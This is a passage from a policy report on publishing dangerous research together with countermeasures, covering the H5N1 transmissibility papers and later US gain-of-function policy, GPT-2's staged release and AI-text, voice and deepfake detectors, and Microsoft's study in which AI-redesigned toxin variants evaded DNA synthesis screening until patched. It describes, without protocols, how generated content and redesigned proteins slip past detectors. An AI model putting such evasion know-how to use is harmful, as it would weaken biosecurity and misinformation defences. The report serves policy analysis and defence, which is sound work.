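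The members split over Fouchier's paper partly because they disagreed about how dangerous his airborne virus was. Most thought that it was no longer highly dangerous to the animals it infected, so the paper would not help anyone do serious harm in the near future. The six dissenters thought that it looked as dangerous as the original strain and that an attacker could use the paper directly. The majority agreed that the virus's danger mattered, since they asked Fouchier to leave out anything that would help someone build a virus that was both airborne and highly dangerous.

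### The promised benefits

The first benefit the researchers claimed was better surveillance. Fouchier's group described a set of genetic changes, each of which other scientists had already seen on its own in wild viruses. A laboratory testing samples from birds or pigs might therefore look for several of these changes together and give an early warning if it found them.

Most of the board found this plausible, but wrote that researchers still had to show it would work. The dissenters argued that viruses in the wild might evolve differently from viruses in a laboratory, that a published list of changes might distract people from more important ones, and that existing monitoring was too slow to catch a highly contagious flu virus before it spread. The Congressional Research Service reported similar doubts among experts a year later. It also quoted Kawaoka's own view that laboratories should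 look for the traits that make a virus dangerous and worry less about specific changes. He may well have been right, but monitoring for traits gains less from an exact published list of changes.

The second benefit was vaccine preparation. Governments could use the results to decide whether to maintain their stockpiles of H5N1 vaccine and which strains new vaccines should target. Kawaoka's group had also tested existing vaccines and antiviral drugs and found that they worked against its new virus. This was the closest either paper came to a countermeasure that was ready at publication. However, the tests covered only that virus and did not show that the vaccines and drugs would work against others that somebody might make with the same knowledge.

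The dissenters did not expect defenders to benefit fully from Fouchier's data in the near term. The majority wrote only that the data "may benefit" public health. The board set no date for better surveillance or vaccines and named nobody to check on progress. Both papers would easily have met a pairing requirement that could be satisfied with promises, since almost any dangerous result might eventually help someone build a defence.

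Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish between a warning and a technical insight. Here, the warning was that H5N1 could become contagious among mammals, which gave governments an immediate reason to spend more on preparation. The board's first proposal would have published the warning without the methods. Full publication added the technical insight, which surveillance laboratories wanted and an attacker would also have wanted. Sharing it with only the laboratories would have required somebody to control who read it.

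### The virologists' defence

Many flu researchers thought the board had misjudged the risks. They believed that a pandemic was more likely to come from nature, and that secrecy would slow down the people trying to prevent one. The 39 researchers who paused their experiments still defended the work as safe and important. Experts at a WHO meeting in Geneva concluded that the benefits of full publication outweighed the risks.

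Supporters of publication also argued that if the United States withheld results obtained from other countries' virus samples, some countries might stop sending them. Flu scientists depend on samples from countries where bird flu circulates, and under an international agreement those countries provide them in return for a share in the benefits of the research. Most of the board shared this worry in March. It is the strongest argument for publication, because a drop in sample sharing would have weakened surveillance whether or not the two papers proved useful.

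It was also unclear how much protection redaction would have given. The board noted that both groups had used well-known techniques, but repeating the work still took skills that can't be learned from a paper. Redaction would mainly have stopped people in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, who could repeat the work with the missing details but not without them. Nobody knew how many of these people wanted to start a pandemic.

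### Why restricted sharing failed

The board's first recommendation depended on a system for sending the withheld details to approved readers, which officials promised in December 2011 to try to set up. By March they had given up, as the board member Michael Imperiale explained in WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012). Officials told the board that legal and security obstacles made it impossible to share the papers with only some people, so the remaining options were to publish everything or nothing.

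Another member, Ken Berns, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that "no agency was willing to take it on." The second vote is therefore weak evidence that the board had come to trust the promised benefits. Some members may have preferred restricted access over both remaining choices.

Export controls were the most awkward obstacle. These laws restrict sending technology with possible military uses abroad, and they cover information as well as equipment. Basic research is normally exempt because scientists share it openly. When Fouchier and Kawaoka agreed to withhold details to keep them from attackers, they lost the exemption, and the Dutch and US controls took effect. This made it harder to show the details to foreign health officials. Even for the board's own meeting in March, the organisers needed export licences from both governments before foreign experts could read the revised papers, and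 the experts had to hand back their paper copies.

A pairing requirement could create the same problem. According to the Congressional Research Service, US-funded research loses its exemption from export rules if the government requires a security review before publication. In a field those rules cover, a university might then need a licence before a foreign student could work on the project.

The Dutch government kept its export controls in place after the board changed its mind. It wanted to act before Fouchier formally submitted his revised paper, because after that *Science* would have had a constitutional right to publish it in the United States. In April 2012 he said he would submit it without an export permit, CIDRAP reported in *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). He later applied for a permit and got it. If he had submitted the paper without one,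 he might have faced up to six years in prison, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court and lost in September 2013. An appeal court annulled that ruling in July 2015 because the case was moot once Fouchier had his licence. After almost four years, Dutch scientists still had no clear answer on whether they needed the state's permission to publish basic research.

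The Freedom of Information Act would also have applied to any US agency that stored the details. Anyone can request an agency's records under the act, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Classifying the papers would have provided an exemption, but it would also have shut out most of the foreign scientists who were supposed to benefit.

Restricting access also required someone to decide who qualified, run the system and punish anyone who passed the details on. Some information was already circulating, since Fouchier had described his work in Malta before the board saw the manuscript. The Congressional Research Service thought the government could overcome these practical problems with enough money, and pointed out that the government already vetted scientists who handle the most dangerous pathogens. But nobody could build such a system in three months while two finished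 papers waited. *Nature*'s editors announced that they would not consider redaction or restricted access again. *Science*'s editors favoured an international system, and in 2025 the journal accepted tiered access to the data behind a paper on AI-designed proteins.

### Review before the experiment

The board had said for years that scientists and funders should look for misuse risks early in a project. NIH funded both studies but did not know the results could be misused until the authors submitted their papers. Ehrlich argues that it should have known. Expert reports in 2004 and 2007 had listed types of experiment that needed extra care, and the H5N1 work was clearly among them.

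Reviewing an experiment before it begins leaves more choices than reviewing the finished paper. A funder can ask for a safer method or a weaker strain, agree with the researchers on how to announce the results, or refuse to pay. A journal editor can publish the paper, publish part of it or reject it, and rejected authors can go to another journal or post the paper online. By the time the editor sees the paper, the virus already exists, so a laboratory accident could release it whatever the editor decides.

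In the same week as the board's second vote, the US government introduced a policy of this kind. It covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven types of result, such as making a pathogen more contagious. NIH checked 785 projects, including both its own and outside ones, and found ten that needed special precautions, seven of them on influenza. Epstein concludes that the policy would have applied to both H5N1 studies. The low count suggests that early review doesn't have to burden many scientists, although a longer list of pathogens would have flagged more projects.

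In February 2013 the health department went further and set seven conditions for funding experiments that might make H5N1 contagious among mammals. One condition was that the researchers expected to share their results widely. Officials would therefore decide on publication before the work began, and would not fund research too dangerous to publish.

Another condition, which Epstein calls the "No Blue Sky" principle, was that nature could produce the virus. Otherwise, a defence against it would be useless unless the researchers' own virus escaped or somebody copied it. This is a good test for pairing in any field, because a countermeasure is worth little if it only protects against a threat the research created.

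Early review can miss dangerous results that come as a surprise. In 2001 researchers working on fertility and pest control accidentally altered a mousepox virus so that vaccination no longer protected mice. Nobody reading their proposal would have expected that. AI models can likewise turn out to have abilities that nobody planned. A review before training can catch the dangers people foresee, but someone has to look again during the work and before publication. In 2014 defenders of this kind of virus research, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, argued instead that unexpected results make risk-benefit assessments unreliable.

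### US policy from 2014 to 2026

Accidents brought the issue back in 2014. Government laboratories mishandled live anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None involved gain-of-function experiments, but on 17 October the White House stopped new funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Agency heads could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

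After two public symposia, an outside risk-benefit analysis and another NSABB report, the health department adopted a new framework in December 2017, under which a panel above the funding agency would review proposals to create enhanced pathogens that might cause a pandemic. According to Reason (2025), critics complained that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and approved almost all of them. The panel could judge only the projects that reached it, and its record could mean either that it was lenient or that few researchers proposed such work.

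In May 2024 the Biden administration combined the separate rules into one policy. Epstein criticises it for dropping the "No Blue Sky" principle, although officials still had to find that the benefits of the research justified the risk of a pandemic. In May 2025, as the policy was about to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that halted it, suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement.

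The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026. It ends federal funding for research that could cause serious harm to society by producing any of seven results, including a more contagious pathogen or one that resists treatment. An independent panel must review proposals that might fall under this ban before an agency can fund them. Researchers who get an unexpected dangerous result must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours, and anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

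Researchers can't get around the ban by promising safeguards. For borderline work, they have to submit a risk mitigation plan that shows how they will avoid the banned research, not how they will do it safely. Possible medical benefits still count when officials decide whether a project is dangerous enough to ban. The government suggests that editors consider stricter review for papers on borderline work but gives journals no new duties, so nearly all of the control now comes before the experiment.

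Scientists have criticized the policy for different reasons. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, says the policy is so uncertain in practice that it could prove either too loose or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article the Chinese news site republished from another outlet. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist, expects it to discourage infectious disease research generally. The article also reports that 40 projects have been on hold since 2025 and that about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argues for spending on safer laboratories and better training instead of prohibition.

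The paused projects can't resume until the new review panel exists and agencies have issued guidance on how they will apply the rules, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The panel was due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November. By early December, press coverage gave little sign that the government had met either deadline.

The ban does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person on a US list of concern. A scientist may use software to design a new biological agent, but the rules apply once a funding proposal includes plans to make it. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI.

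## Text and voice generators published with their own detectors

Developers of text and speech generators have come closer than most researchers to publishing each capability with a matching countermeasure, because a team that can build a generator can usually build a detector too. Since 2019 several of them have published a generator, or a paper about one, together with a tool for recognising its output. These tools mostly worked well on the generator they were built for, but often much worse on other generators and on later ones.

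### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a short prompt for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but at first published only the smallest of four versions, which differed in their number of parameters, the values a model learns during training. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or mass-produce abuse on social media. OpenAI released the four versions over nine months.

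| 2019 | Version released | Help with detection |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | None |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on misuse and detection |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector |

MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI began to call this a "staged release" only in May. Some researchers considered it a smart precaution, and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. During the delay, four universities and institutes studied the model under a legal agreement or through a restricted interface, a form of structured access.

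OpenAI gave several reasons for publishing the largest version in November. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although its staff mostly monitored public forums, where governments would be unlikely to reveal their plans. Researchers at Cornell University had also asked people how credible they found the model's text. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, so publishing the largest seemed to add little danger. OpenAI released a detector with the model but did not cite the detector's quality as a reason for publishing, and considered it too weak to use alone.

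### What the 95% detector could do

The simple detector from May counted words and pairs of words. In a test where humans had written half the texts, so guessing would score 50%, it was right 88% of the time on the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% on the largest. For the November detector, OpenAI retrained RoBERTa, a language model with a different design, to tell GPT-2's text from ordinary web pages. This detector was right about 95% of the time on the largest version.

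OpenAI had written in August that a detector in real use would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, because it must catch a good share of the fakes while wrongly flagging very few human writers. The company recommended combining the detector with human judgment and metadata, such as how many accounts post from the same internet address.

The 95% also depended on the rule used to choose each word. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a separate rule then picks one, either from all the words or from only the likeliest, such as the top 40. Solaiman and colleagues trained a detector on text that the largest GPT-2 had written under the 40-word rule. It recognised such text with about 99% accuracy, but when the same model drew from all the words, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is no better than chance. Training on text from a more flexible rule fixed most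 of this problem.

Accuracy also depended on the size of the model the detector had learned from. With that better training, a detector that had learned from the smallest GPT-2 was about 99% accurate on the smallest version and about 79% on the largest. A detector that had learned from the largest version was at least 96% accurate on all four. A detector built only for OpenAI's February model would have been a poor defence by November.

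OpenAI may have helped defenders most by publishing the sample texts in May. These included text from the largest version of the model, so people could start building detectors six months before that version was available. The samples helped attackers much less than the model would have, since nobody can generate new propaganda from a fixed set of texts. The detector released in November worked better on text from sources it had not been trained on, but OpenAI admitted that people with a copy of it could use it to evade detection better.

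### Two students repeat the work

OpenAI soon lost control of the timetable. By August, more than five groups had told the company that they had replicated GPT-2. Before OpenAI released its largest version, two master's students at Brown University published a model of the same size. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimate in *OpenGPT-2* that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided. The students had no earlier experience with language models and wanted to show that many other people could do the same.

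The students' reproduction of OpenAI's model made it more likely that the potential misusers OpenAI worried about could get such a model even if OpenAI didn't release its own. The students adapted the published code of Grover, the fake news generator, and reused most of its settings. Grover's makers had published that code partly to help defenders, but within months it also helped the students reproduce a model that OpenAI was withholding for safety.

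The students also justified their release as a defence, since they believed large language models were the best tool for recognising generated text. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that researchers often delay publishing a software flaw by only about a month, so OpenAI's much longer delay was excessive. But a month gives the software maker time to patch the flaw, and nobody had a comparable fix for convincing fake text.

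Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish his own full-size replica on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. After talking to other researchers, he kept it private. Staged release therefore depended on the restraint of people who had never agreed to it. It can also fail through a leak. In 2022, the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its makers first offered it as a hosted service only, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

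The students' work also had a benefit. To train their model, they had to rebuild the collection of web pages that OpenAI had kept private, and they published their version. Four years later, people were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

### Grover as its own detector

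The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI introduced Grover in May 2019. It writes a news article to match a given headline, date, author and news site name. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) used Grover to rewrite propaganda from real websites and asked paid participants to rate the results. The rewritten articles scored 2.42 out of 3 for trustworthiness, compared with 2.19 for the human-written originals.

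The team then tested which program could best recognise Grover's articles. They trained each detector on 5,000 human articles and 5,000 from Grover, then had it classify 8,000 new articles one at a time. For each pairing of generator and detector, they used the word-picking setting that had made detection hardest in a trial run. A detector built from the largest Grover was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best existing alternative. Zellers and colleagues concluded that the best defence against Grover was Grover itself, and that researchers should therefore release strong generators.

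The comparison was uneven, however, because the best detector had 1.5 billion parameters and none of the others had more than 355 million. Against the largest generator, a 355-million-parameter Grover detector scored 79.5% and a GPT-2 detector of the same size scored 70.1%. Grover's advantage at detecting Grover-generated text was therefore about 9 points at equal size, and the rest of the gap came from using a bigger model.

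Zellers and colleagues had a plausible explanation for the advantage. Grover usually picked each word from only the most likely candidates, which together made up, for example, 96% of the probability. Human writers have no such limit. If a human's word falls inside that group 96% of the time, the chance that all *n* words of a text do is 0.96 to the power *n*, which is under 2% for 100 words and practically zero for a full article. A text with no words from outside the group is therefore suspicious. But detecting this requires knowing which words the generator rated unlikely, and another copy of Grover gives the closest estimate.

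This explanation suggests why such a detector might become less accurate on newer generators. A new generator assigns different probabilities to words, and its users may select words by a different rule. Grover nevertheless recognised news articles from one generator it had not been trained on, the largest GPT-2, with 96% accuracy.

OpenAI's results weakened the case for releasing generators. Solaiman and colleagues found that a detector built from RoBERTa, which is not a text generator, consistently recognised GPT-2's writing better than a detector of similar capacity built from GPT-2. In that case, defenders needed a large amount of GPT-2's text, but not the model itself. Tests of Grover also showed the value of samples. A detector trained with very few articles from the largest Grover did little better than guessing. When the team added articles from a smaller Grover to the training set,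 16 to 256 articles from the largest one were enough for about 78% accuracy.

### What releasing Grover gave each side

Rowan Zellers, who led the project, defended the release in an article in The Gradient, *Why We Released Grover*. Training the largest Grover cost only about $35,000, so he expected any serious propagandist to build something bigger. He also thought Grover's articles were still too clumsy and too hard to control to do much damage. The team published the code and the smaller models straight away and shared the largest with more than 30 research groups that applied for it. It made the largest model available to everyone in September 2019.

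Zellers disliked vetting applicants, which took a lot of time and relied on rules his team had invented alone. Having just published a generator with its own detector, he made an early call for the field to agree on norms that would discourage "premature release of attacks without accompanied defenses", perhaps by letting reviewers vote on whether to release a trained model.

Grover's detector was available from the start, unlike most countermeasures, but propagandists could also use it to discard the articles it flagged. *Exploring Semantic Perturbations on Grover* (2023) recounts that this helped a hypothetical attacker only temporarily, until the detector had trained on more of the attacker's articles. For that to work outside a laboratory, someone has to collect those articles, recognise them as fake by some other means, and keep retraining the detector for as long as people use it. A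 research team that has moved on to its next project has little reason to do this work.

Outside researchers at the Middlebury Institute tested Grover's detector on text from a version of GPT-2 they had retrained on extremist writing. The detector missed most of that text, but it almost never flagged human writing as machine-written. Solaiman and colleagues point out that such a detector can still help someone investigating a network of accounts. If the network publishes 500 articles and the detector flags only 2% of them, the investigator has ten strong hints that a machine is involved. The same detector gives almost no help to a reader who wants to know whether one particular article is genuine.

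### OpenAI's second attempt

OpenAI published another detector in January 2023, two months after launching ChatGPT. It was meant to identify text from many developers' models. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reported that the detector recognised 26% of AI-written texts in a set of difficult English examples and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. It was very unreliable on texts shorter than 1,000 characters, and people could evade it by editing the text.

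These numbers are not directly comparable with the 95% from 2019, because the examples were harder and came from many models. OpenAI described the new detector as significantly more reliable than the old one on text from recent models, so the GPT-2 detector had probably become even less useful by then. OpenAI withdrew the new detector on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

OpenAI had at least measured the detector's performance and published the poor results. The detector would have satisfied a pairing rule that required only that one exist, but not a rule with a minimum standard. Under the stricter rule, someone would have had to decide whether to hold back ChatGPT until there was a better detector.

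### Old detectors and new models

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested whether a detector still works after a new model is released. They took 4,000 abstracts published in the journal *PNAS* before ChatGPT existed and had 23 language model versions, released by OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba between June 2023 and August 2026, reduce each abstract to its key points and then rewrite it. They set each of their own detectors to flag 1% of human abstracts and counted how many rewrites it caught.

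| Training text | Text to judge | Rewrites caught |
|---|---|---|
| The same version | Each of the 23 versions | 99.9% (median) |
| The developer's earlier versions | 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors | 95.4% (median) |
| Earlier OpenAI versions | GPT-5 | 26.6% |
| Earlier Meta versions | Muse-Glimmer | 3.8% |
| GPT-4 only | GPT-5 and every later OpenAI version | At most 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 only | Qwen3.8 (also from Alibaba) | 86% |
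| One of the three GPT-5.6 versions | GPT-4 | At most 0.2% |

A detector usually still works on the next model release, then suddenly fails on a later one. Its age is a poor predictor of whether it will work. The Qwen2.5 detector still worked several generations later, but detectors trained on everything Meta had released before Muse-Glimmer caught almost none of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Knowing who developed the model doesn't help much either, since a detector trained on a 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites from Meta's Llama 3.3. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) also found that detectors transferred well in both directions between some GPT models.

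Differences in vocabulary explain much of the pattern. Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often each version used each word, with a measure that is 0 when two versions use words identically and 1 when they share none. The more two versions differed, the worse a detector for one did on the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the two versions on which detector performance collapsed, differed most from their predecessors. Anyone with a sample of a new model's text can make this comparison, so it could show early that a detector needs retraining.

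OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, still available after seven years, and three other free detectors each missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every version. A pairing rule that required nothing after publication would leave behind detectors like these.

The same experiments also support pairing. A detector caught 97.4% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites after training on only about 3,200 of them. If Meta had supplied that much text before the release, defenders could have been ready on the first day. Supplying samples is also much less work than building a detector.

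Yet if every developer supplied a separate detector, someone would have to run them all. Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 of their detectors and flagged an abstract if any one detector did. Each detector alone wrongly flagged about 1% of human abstracts, but together they flagged 11.9%. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 versions wrongly flagged only 0.8%, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, and more training text did not solve the problem.

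These detectors were relatively simple, and the study covers only one kind of writing from one journal. But Nakajima and Mizuno found a similar weakness in version 3.3.2 of Pangram, a commercial detector that the AI conference NeurIPS and the journal *PNAS Nexus* have used on submissions. It wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, but it missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Pangram replaced that version at the end of September 2026.

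### General-purpose models as detectors

A newer approach is to ask a leading language model with no special training whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues tried this on more than 36,000 documents, including essays, news and fiction. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Pangram's newer version 4.1 also caught 97% and flagged no human texts. One of the study's authors works at Pangram.

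This looks far better than the results on *PNAS* abstracts, but the two studies set different tasks. The abstracts were short, and their ideas came from human scientists. Desai and colleagues' documents averaged about 750 words, and the 97% covers only texts whose ideas and wording both came from an AI. When an AI had rewritten or polished a human's text, the best model in a smaller sample, Claude Fable 5.2, recognised it 81% of the time. Some of those edits changed only a few words, so they may have been impossible to detect. Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on these texts, because the company defines AI editing differently.

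A detector can also score well on a public test because it has learned patterns specific to that test. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) describes a detector that scored about 97 out of 100 on a standard benchmark, but concludes that such scores don't reliably predict performance on new material. Desai and colleagues checked for this with 200 stories that appeared after the models' training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

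General-purpose models may also stay effective longer than a detector that is trained once and never updated. In the smaller sample, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Fable 5.2. Defenders who switch to each new model get these improvements without building anything. Zellers was partly right that strong generators make strong detectors, but defenders can now get that benefit by paying to use a model, without its developer having to publish the trained parameters.

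Attackers can pay to use the same models. OpenAI could have kept its detector private in 2019, but now nobody can stop a forger from asking a public chatbot whether an article looks artificial. The ability can also be misused to unmask anonymous writers. Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. Desai and colleagues therefore published a capability paper themselves, and they admit that defences against this loss of anonymity are limited.

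### Voices and faces

Meta's *Voicebox* (2023) described a system that can generate speech in a particular voice or replace a missing part of a recording. Meta withheld the model because of the risk of misuse. To address that risk, the paper also presented a classifier that distinguished real speech from speech the system had generated.

The classifier easily separated original recordings from generated ones, but it could just as easily separate original recordings from copies that had only been passed through a vocoder, the component that turns a model's output into sound. It had probably learned to recognise the vocoder. The team therefore ran a harder test in which both the real and the generated speech had passed through the vocoder. The classifier was still reliable when Voicebox had generated 90% of a recording. It made mistakes when most of a recording was genuine, as it would be if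 a fraudster changed one sum of money in a real voice message, because it averaged its predictions over many short stretches of sound.

This is a good example of a team testing its own countermeasure severely enough to find a weakness. But because Meta withheld the model, most of the protection came from restricting access, and the classifier had little to detect outside the company.

ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, released a classifier to detect them. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) tested the classifier on 50 real recordings and 50 from ElevenLabs, all with added noise and compression, and it made no mistakes. It failed on synthetic speech from two other sources. The researchers' own detector was slightly less accurate on ElevenLabs voices, at 95.8%, but also worked on other generators. A bank that receives a suspicious call doesn't know which company's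 software the caller used, so the researchers' detector would usually be more useful to it, but a rule requiring each developer to recognise only its own output would favour the ElevenLabs classifier.

FaceForensics++, published in 2019, contains 1,000 real videos and copies altered with four face-editing methods. Some of its creators had invented two of those methods, Face2Face and NeuralTextures, so they knew the techniques well and could produce large numbers of fakes for others to train detectors on, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-2's text. Any such collection is limited to the methods its creators included.

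*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) measured how well detectors that did well on academic datasets could identify fakes people had actually encountered. It used 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 2024, collected from social media and from users of a detection service. The material covered 88 websites and 52 languages. The benchmark scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

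Leading open-source detectors scored 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images than they had on earlier benchmarks. A drop of that size would leave even a detector with a perfect score close to guessing. Material submitted to a detection service is probably harder to judge than the average post, so the drop may overstate how often these detectors fail in ordinary use. Commercial detectors and detectors retrained on the new material did better, but none matched human forensic analysts.

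## AI-designed proteins and the repair of DNA order screening

Detection is easier when the people it is meant to stop all have to go through a few suppliers. Fake speech and text can come from anywhere, but someone who designs a toxic protein on a computer has to make it before it can hurt anyone, and usually needs DNA from a company that can check the order. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft found that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that these checks missed them, and they helped repair the checks before telling the public. Their work, the Paraphrase Project, is the fullest example so far of a dangerous AI capability published together with its countermeasure.

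### How companies screen DNA orders

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. Their order determines the protein's shape and much of what it does. Cells read that order from DNA. A scientist who wants to study a new protein therefore sends a DNA sequence to a synthesis company, which makes the DNA and ships it within days, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*.

Many DNA synthesis companies first use software to compare the ordered sequence with databases of known toxins and pathogens and flag close matches for review. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes a second check, in which the company looks at who is ordering and whether the stated purpose is plausible. According to *Beyond sequence similarity*, the software can rule out only known dangerous sequences and close variants of them.

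Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, call synthesis a choke point because it turns a digital design into physical material. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), by the US think tank IFP, compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. A DNA order can reveal a lot about the buyer's plans, unlike an order for pipettes. Only about 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA, and roughly 70% of them are in the United States, China and the European Union.

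Screening began as a voluntary practice. Since 2010, competitors have worked out common screening rules through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which has more than 40 member companies and organisations in ten countries.

### From a workshop to a patch

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing an October 2023 workshop on AI and biosecurity and wanted a concrete case for participants to discuss. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available design software could rewrite a toxic protein to evade screening while keeping its shape. Wittmann generated thousands of variants of the poison ricin on a computer. Two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the variants through their screening software, which missed them.

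*Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reports that a White House biosecurity official brought the study to the workshop and told Horvitz he probably shouldn't distribute it. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff and followed coordinated vulnerability disclosure, so a small group worked on a fix in confidence before the public learned of the weakness.

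| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Horvitz and Wittmann show the ricin study to a few people |
| Within about two weeks of the discovery | The main screening tools get a first patch |
| About July 2024 | The team tells IGSC members about the weakness and the updated software |
| December 2024 | The team publishes a preprint that leaves out many details |
| 2 October 2025 | *Science* publishes the full study, with the most sensitive material under restricted access |

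The first patch only had to recognise rewritten ricin. The team spent most of its ten confidential months finding out whether the repaired tools could also recognise rewritten versions of other proteins. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that companies have now adopted the patches globally, but gives no number.

Most IGSC members therefore heard about the weakness roughly nine months after its discovery. The design software was free, so somebody else could have found the same weakness during that time. The team accepted this risk to have a tested fix ready when it told most members. There is no sign that anyone took advantage of the delay, and IFP knows of no case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

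### What the four tools caught

The larger test covered 72 proteins, of which 62 were toxins, mostly ones under export controls, and ten came from viruses. *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (American Institute of Chemical Engineers, 2025) reports that the team used three open-source AI models to generate 76,080 variants. Four developers of screening software then tested their tools on the sequences, both before and after patching the tools. All of this took place on computers, and the team made none of the proteins.

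Before patching, the tools recognised nearly all of the natural proteins, but their detection rates for the rewritten ones varied widely. One tool flagged only about 23% of the variants, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, and in some cases the tools caught no ricin variants. After patching, the four tools caught an average of 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

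The screening tools missed about 3% of the variants that were more likely to behave like the original protein. To identify those variants, the team used other software to predict each variant's shape, then scored how reliable the prediction was and how closely the shape matched the original. Only variants that did well on both scores counted. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* omitted this condition and reported that the tools missed about 3% of variants.

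After patching, the average detection rate across all the variants was 72%, eWeek reports, so an average tool missed about 21,000 of the 76,080. The 3% miss rate for designs likely to work would account for only about 2,300 of these, even if it applied to the whole collection. Roughly nine in ten of the missed variants, or more, were therefore designs that probably wouldn't work. It makes sense not to try to catch these, because flagging harmless DNA takes up companies' and customers' time without protecting anyone.

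The study's weak point is that it also relied on software to predict which variants were likely to work. In Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025), Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, praised the study but noted its lack of laboratory work. He added that treaties against biological weapons might forbid such a test. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University pointed out that turning a sequence into a useful quantity of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. Many of the designs may be impractical to make. The 3% figure could therefore be too high as a measure of the remaining danger, but it could also be too low if the software wrongly ruled out designs that would work.

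A group that included Wittmann has also tried the experiment in a laboratory, using harmless proteins in place of toxins. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cite the result in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* as evidence that the design software tested may not yet be able to make a protein that both works and gets past a patched screening tool. This is reassuring, although a toxin may tolerate redesign better or worse than a harmless protein.

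The test of the patches was only partly independent. Microsoft generated the test sequences, so the screening developers could not pick easy ones. But employees of those developers and of both DNA suppliers co-authored the study, and James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist and chairs the IGSC, helped choose the 72 proteins. The companies had to be involved because only they could run and repair their tools, but they also had an interest in a good result.

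### Deciding what to publish

The team took less time to make the repair than to decide how to describe it publicly. Wittmann recalled on Microsoft's research podcast that the team wrote its first paper within a month and expanded it within two. It then spent one and a half to nearly two years working out what to publish and how.

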